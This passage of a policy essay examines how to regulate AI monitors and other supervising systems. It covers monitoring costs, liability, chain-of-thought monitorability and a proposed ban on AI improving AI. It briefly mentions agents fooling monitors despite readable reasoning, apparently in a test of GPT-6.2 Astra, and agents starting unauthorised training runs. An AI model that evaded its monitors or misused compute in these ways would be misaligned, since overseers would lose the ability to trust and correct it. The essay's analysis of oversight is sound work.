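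The newest figure, from August 2026, is much higher. OpenAI's expanded monitoring has a compute overhead of roughly 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is probably because Anthropic's classifiers look for particular kinds of misuse in a conversation, while OpenAI's monitors have to follow agents through long tasks and sometimes investigate what they did.

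Monitoring that costs 20% of agent spending is expensive for heavy users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median researcher at OpenAI spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile spent $23,000. If monitoring costs rise in proportion to spending, they would be about $480 a day for the median researcher and $4,600 for the one at the 90th percentile. A company that spends $100 a day on computing for its agents would pay $20.

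These figures exclude the people who review alerts and the cost of proving that a monitor works. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day, report burnout. Reviewing an AI agent's work can also take specialist knowledge. When a monitor flags a bank's onboarding agent, for example, the reviewer may have to decide whether the agent's judgement about a customer was defensible or discriminatory. A light check on all traffic reduces computing costs but doesn't make the human review easier.

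### Requirements only where other safeguards go

A rule could largely avoid discouraging companies from adding supervising systems by applying only where they relax other safeguards. A bank that adds an AI approver while its engineers still read every command would have no new duties. Before telling the engineers to stop reading, it would have to show that the approver was good enough to take over. The requirements would fall mainly on companies that are saving labour and can put some of the savings into testing.

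This rule's weakness is that it depends on a company's earlier safeguards. A start-up that has never had human approval relaxes nothing when it launches an agent with only a monitor, so it would have no duties under the rule, and neither would a company with no safeguards at all. To close that gap, the law would need a separate requirement that agents capable of serious harm have adequate safeguards. A company could meet this requirement with a well-tested monitor, human review, fixed limits on the agent, or a combination of these. It would still have to meet the requirement if it removed the monitor, which largely answers the objection for dangerous agents.

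Lighter requirements would be enough for less dangerous agents. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that companies monitor an agent that checks loan applications more than one that summarises meetings. They say companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. A legal duty could change this, as long as it is cheap to comply with for low-risk agents.

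### A ban on AI improving AI

The campaign group ControlAI would prefer to forbid certain kinds of AI control altogether. It proposes national regulators that would license the training of large models, the operation of large data centres and the development of applications. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* also lists prohibitions that would apply even to models too small to need a licence. One of these, "No AIs Improving AIs", would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly. If a company broke the rule, a regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

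A serious argument for the ban is that if AI systems increasingly build their successors, an error or a hidden aim could pass from one generation to the next, and people might understand each generation less than the last. The ban also spares the regulator from deciding what miss rate is acceptable for a grader. Of the six configurations, the ban plainly covers the grader, because its scores are meant to improve another model. It probably doesn't cover an approver that only blocks commands.

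A ban would mean giving up a lot of help with research. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. ControlAI might reply that this is the trend it wants to stop. But the wording would also cover a model that looks for weaknesses in a safety monitor and suggests repairs. It is also unclear whether a coding agent that fixes a bug in a data-loading script has helped to "develop" an AI system, so a ban would need its own test of what it covers.

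*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes a milder approach for companies whose agents do much of their AI development. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as these processes become automated. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission. They should also quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks and maintain strong information security. Under the first recommendation, a company could keep its AI grader but would have to know what the grader rewards.

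ControlAI's list would also prohibit developing or deploying AI systems that have no safety case. This would cover every supervising system without applying any of the five tests, so even a model that checks whether a chatbot is polite would need a safety case, though perhaps a very short one.

### A person's approval for important actions

Another position is that people should approve every consequential action, whatever monitor a company uses. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that democratic legitimacy requires identifiable human authority over AI-mediated decisions. A named person in charge can explain a decision and answer for it, which matters when a public body cuts off a family's benefits.

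Htin is more sceptical in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, and says regulators instinctively rely on a human to manage the risks of AI. Anthropic's experiment supports that scepticism, but its testers answered a stream of quick prompts. A person who gets three requests a day, each with a plain account of what could go wrong and an hour to think about it, might do much better, though the experiment did not test this.

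Keeping the number that low requires sorting the consequential actions from the rest. Even the 720 permission requests in OpenAI's snapshot would be too many for careful review. If a second AI system chooses which 20 of them a person should see, that system becomes the safeguard for the other 700, and no person will review a dangerous action that it classifies as routine. Human approval therefore does not remove the need for requirements on supervising systems, unless fixed rules can do the sorting without AI, such as a rule that sends every payment above $10,000 to a person.

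### Keeping the supervised system monitorable

Requirements on the monitor may also fall on the wrong company. A bank can test its approver, but it cannot make the developer's agent write out its reasoning. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that progress in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

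The policy problem is competition. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo warn that models that do not reason in human language might perform about as well at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers avoided such designs, but any single developer could fear losing customers to a rival that adopted them. Delaney et al. call the overall cost of preserving monitorability, weighed against its benefits to society, the "monitorability tax". If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement may hold, but a large one would presumably require domestic law or an international agreement, with ways to verify that developers comply.

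Developers and governments can begin before anyone knows the size of the tax. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers test how monitorable their models are and publish the results, and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance. Both steps would help the bank compare agents before buying one and know when a new version had become harder to supervise.

These duties would complement requirements on monitors but could not replace them, because an agent can give a full and readable account of its reasoning and still fool the monitor. This may have happened in the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

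### Leaving it to liability

Legislators could also leave the choice of safeguards to companies and make them pay for the harm their AI systems cause. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial from October 2026, calls liability an incomplete answer but notes that the laws already exist and have forced makers of cars, aeroplanes and tobacco to change how they do business. With this approach, nobody has to define a supervising system or choose among the five tests. A company that knows its own agents can decide whether a monitor, a fixed limit or a slower agent is the best way to avoid paying damages.

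*Strict liability* can also reduce the discouragement problem. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a company is generally liable if it knew or should have known about a danger, which adds to the incentive Reed and colleagues describe to do little monitoring. Under strict liability, which applies to activities such as storing toxic chemicals, the company pays for damage even if it did not know about the danger in advance. It therefore gains much less from ignorance and saves money when a monitor prevents harm, although the monitor's records might still help a victim prove what caused the damage.

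A California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Those disputes would be difficult in the cases where the five tests give different answers, such as a mistake that started with an orchestrator and passed through hundreds of subagents, or a faulty answer that a grader rewarded a year earlier.

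Criminal law also has a gap. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that American and English law can normally hold a company responsible for a crime only if a human being had a guilty mind, and an AI system cannot meet that requirement.

Liability depends on somebody being able to find out what happened and who was in charge. Kolt (2026) applies the law on people who act for others to AI agents, and argues that both visibility and liability need new technical and legal infrastructure. Weinstock and two colleagues would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them, as medieval English law distinguished dogs from wolves. A dangerous system with an accountable owner would face closer regulation as well as liability. This seems right for a supervising system at a waterworks, because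 damages paid afterwards are a poor substitute for safe water, and a small supplier might not be able to pay them.

### Principles or detailed rules

Even when legislators know which supervising systems to cover, they have to decide how specific the requirements should be. A principle might require a company to have good evidence that a monitor is reliable enough for the way people depend on it, while a detailed rule might require the monitor to pass 1,500 specified tests without a miss. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off for frontier AI in general. Rules are more certain than principles, and easier and cheaper to enforce, but they encourage companies to tick boxes and go out of date where principles can adapt.

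The 1,500 tests show how box-ticking could happen. If the law published the tests, suppliers would train their monitors on them, and every monitor would pass. Some suppliers would choose easy tests if the law let them choose their own. A principle would let an inspector reject the results in both cases, if the inspector had the expertise to recognise the problem.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. Without close oversight, a developer could interpret the principles to suit itself, as it largely can with its own framework under SB 53. The requirements should probably become more detailed over time.

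This advice depends on seven assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and change quickly; many safety practices are new; developers are best placed to improve them; developers' incentives differ from the public interest; regulators lack expertise and information; regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules; and developers can cope with uncertainty. If these do not hold, Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules may be better.

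All seven seem reasonable for a frontier developer's internal monitors. NIST's survey found that methods for monitoring AI were immature, and OpenAI rebuilt much of its own system within a few months. A rule written in June 2026 might have required something that OpenAI had replaced by October.

The assumptions fit a warehouse robot's safety stop much less well. Engineers have decades of experience with stopping distances and integrity levels, and the manufacturer may have no special knowledge of AI. Detailed rules suit the stop as a whole better, even if engineers still need new methods for the model that recognises people.

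Some requirements are simple enough to be rules for almost any supervising system that can cause serious harm. These include a safe state for when the system gives no answer, separate figures for misses and false alarms, and new tests after a change. For now, general principles rather than fixed rules could cover how low the miss rate must be and which tests are realistic enough to show it.

Small companies are the hardest to fit into this scheme because they are the least likely to cope with uncertainty, as it assumes companies can. A company with ten employees and a rented coding agent can't afford the lawyers and engineers that OpenAI can hire to work out what "good evidence" means. By ICLE's argument, it might respond by monitoring less. Such a company would do better with a short list of fixed requirements and an approver whose supplier has already done the testing.
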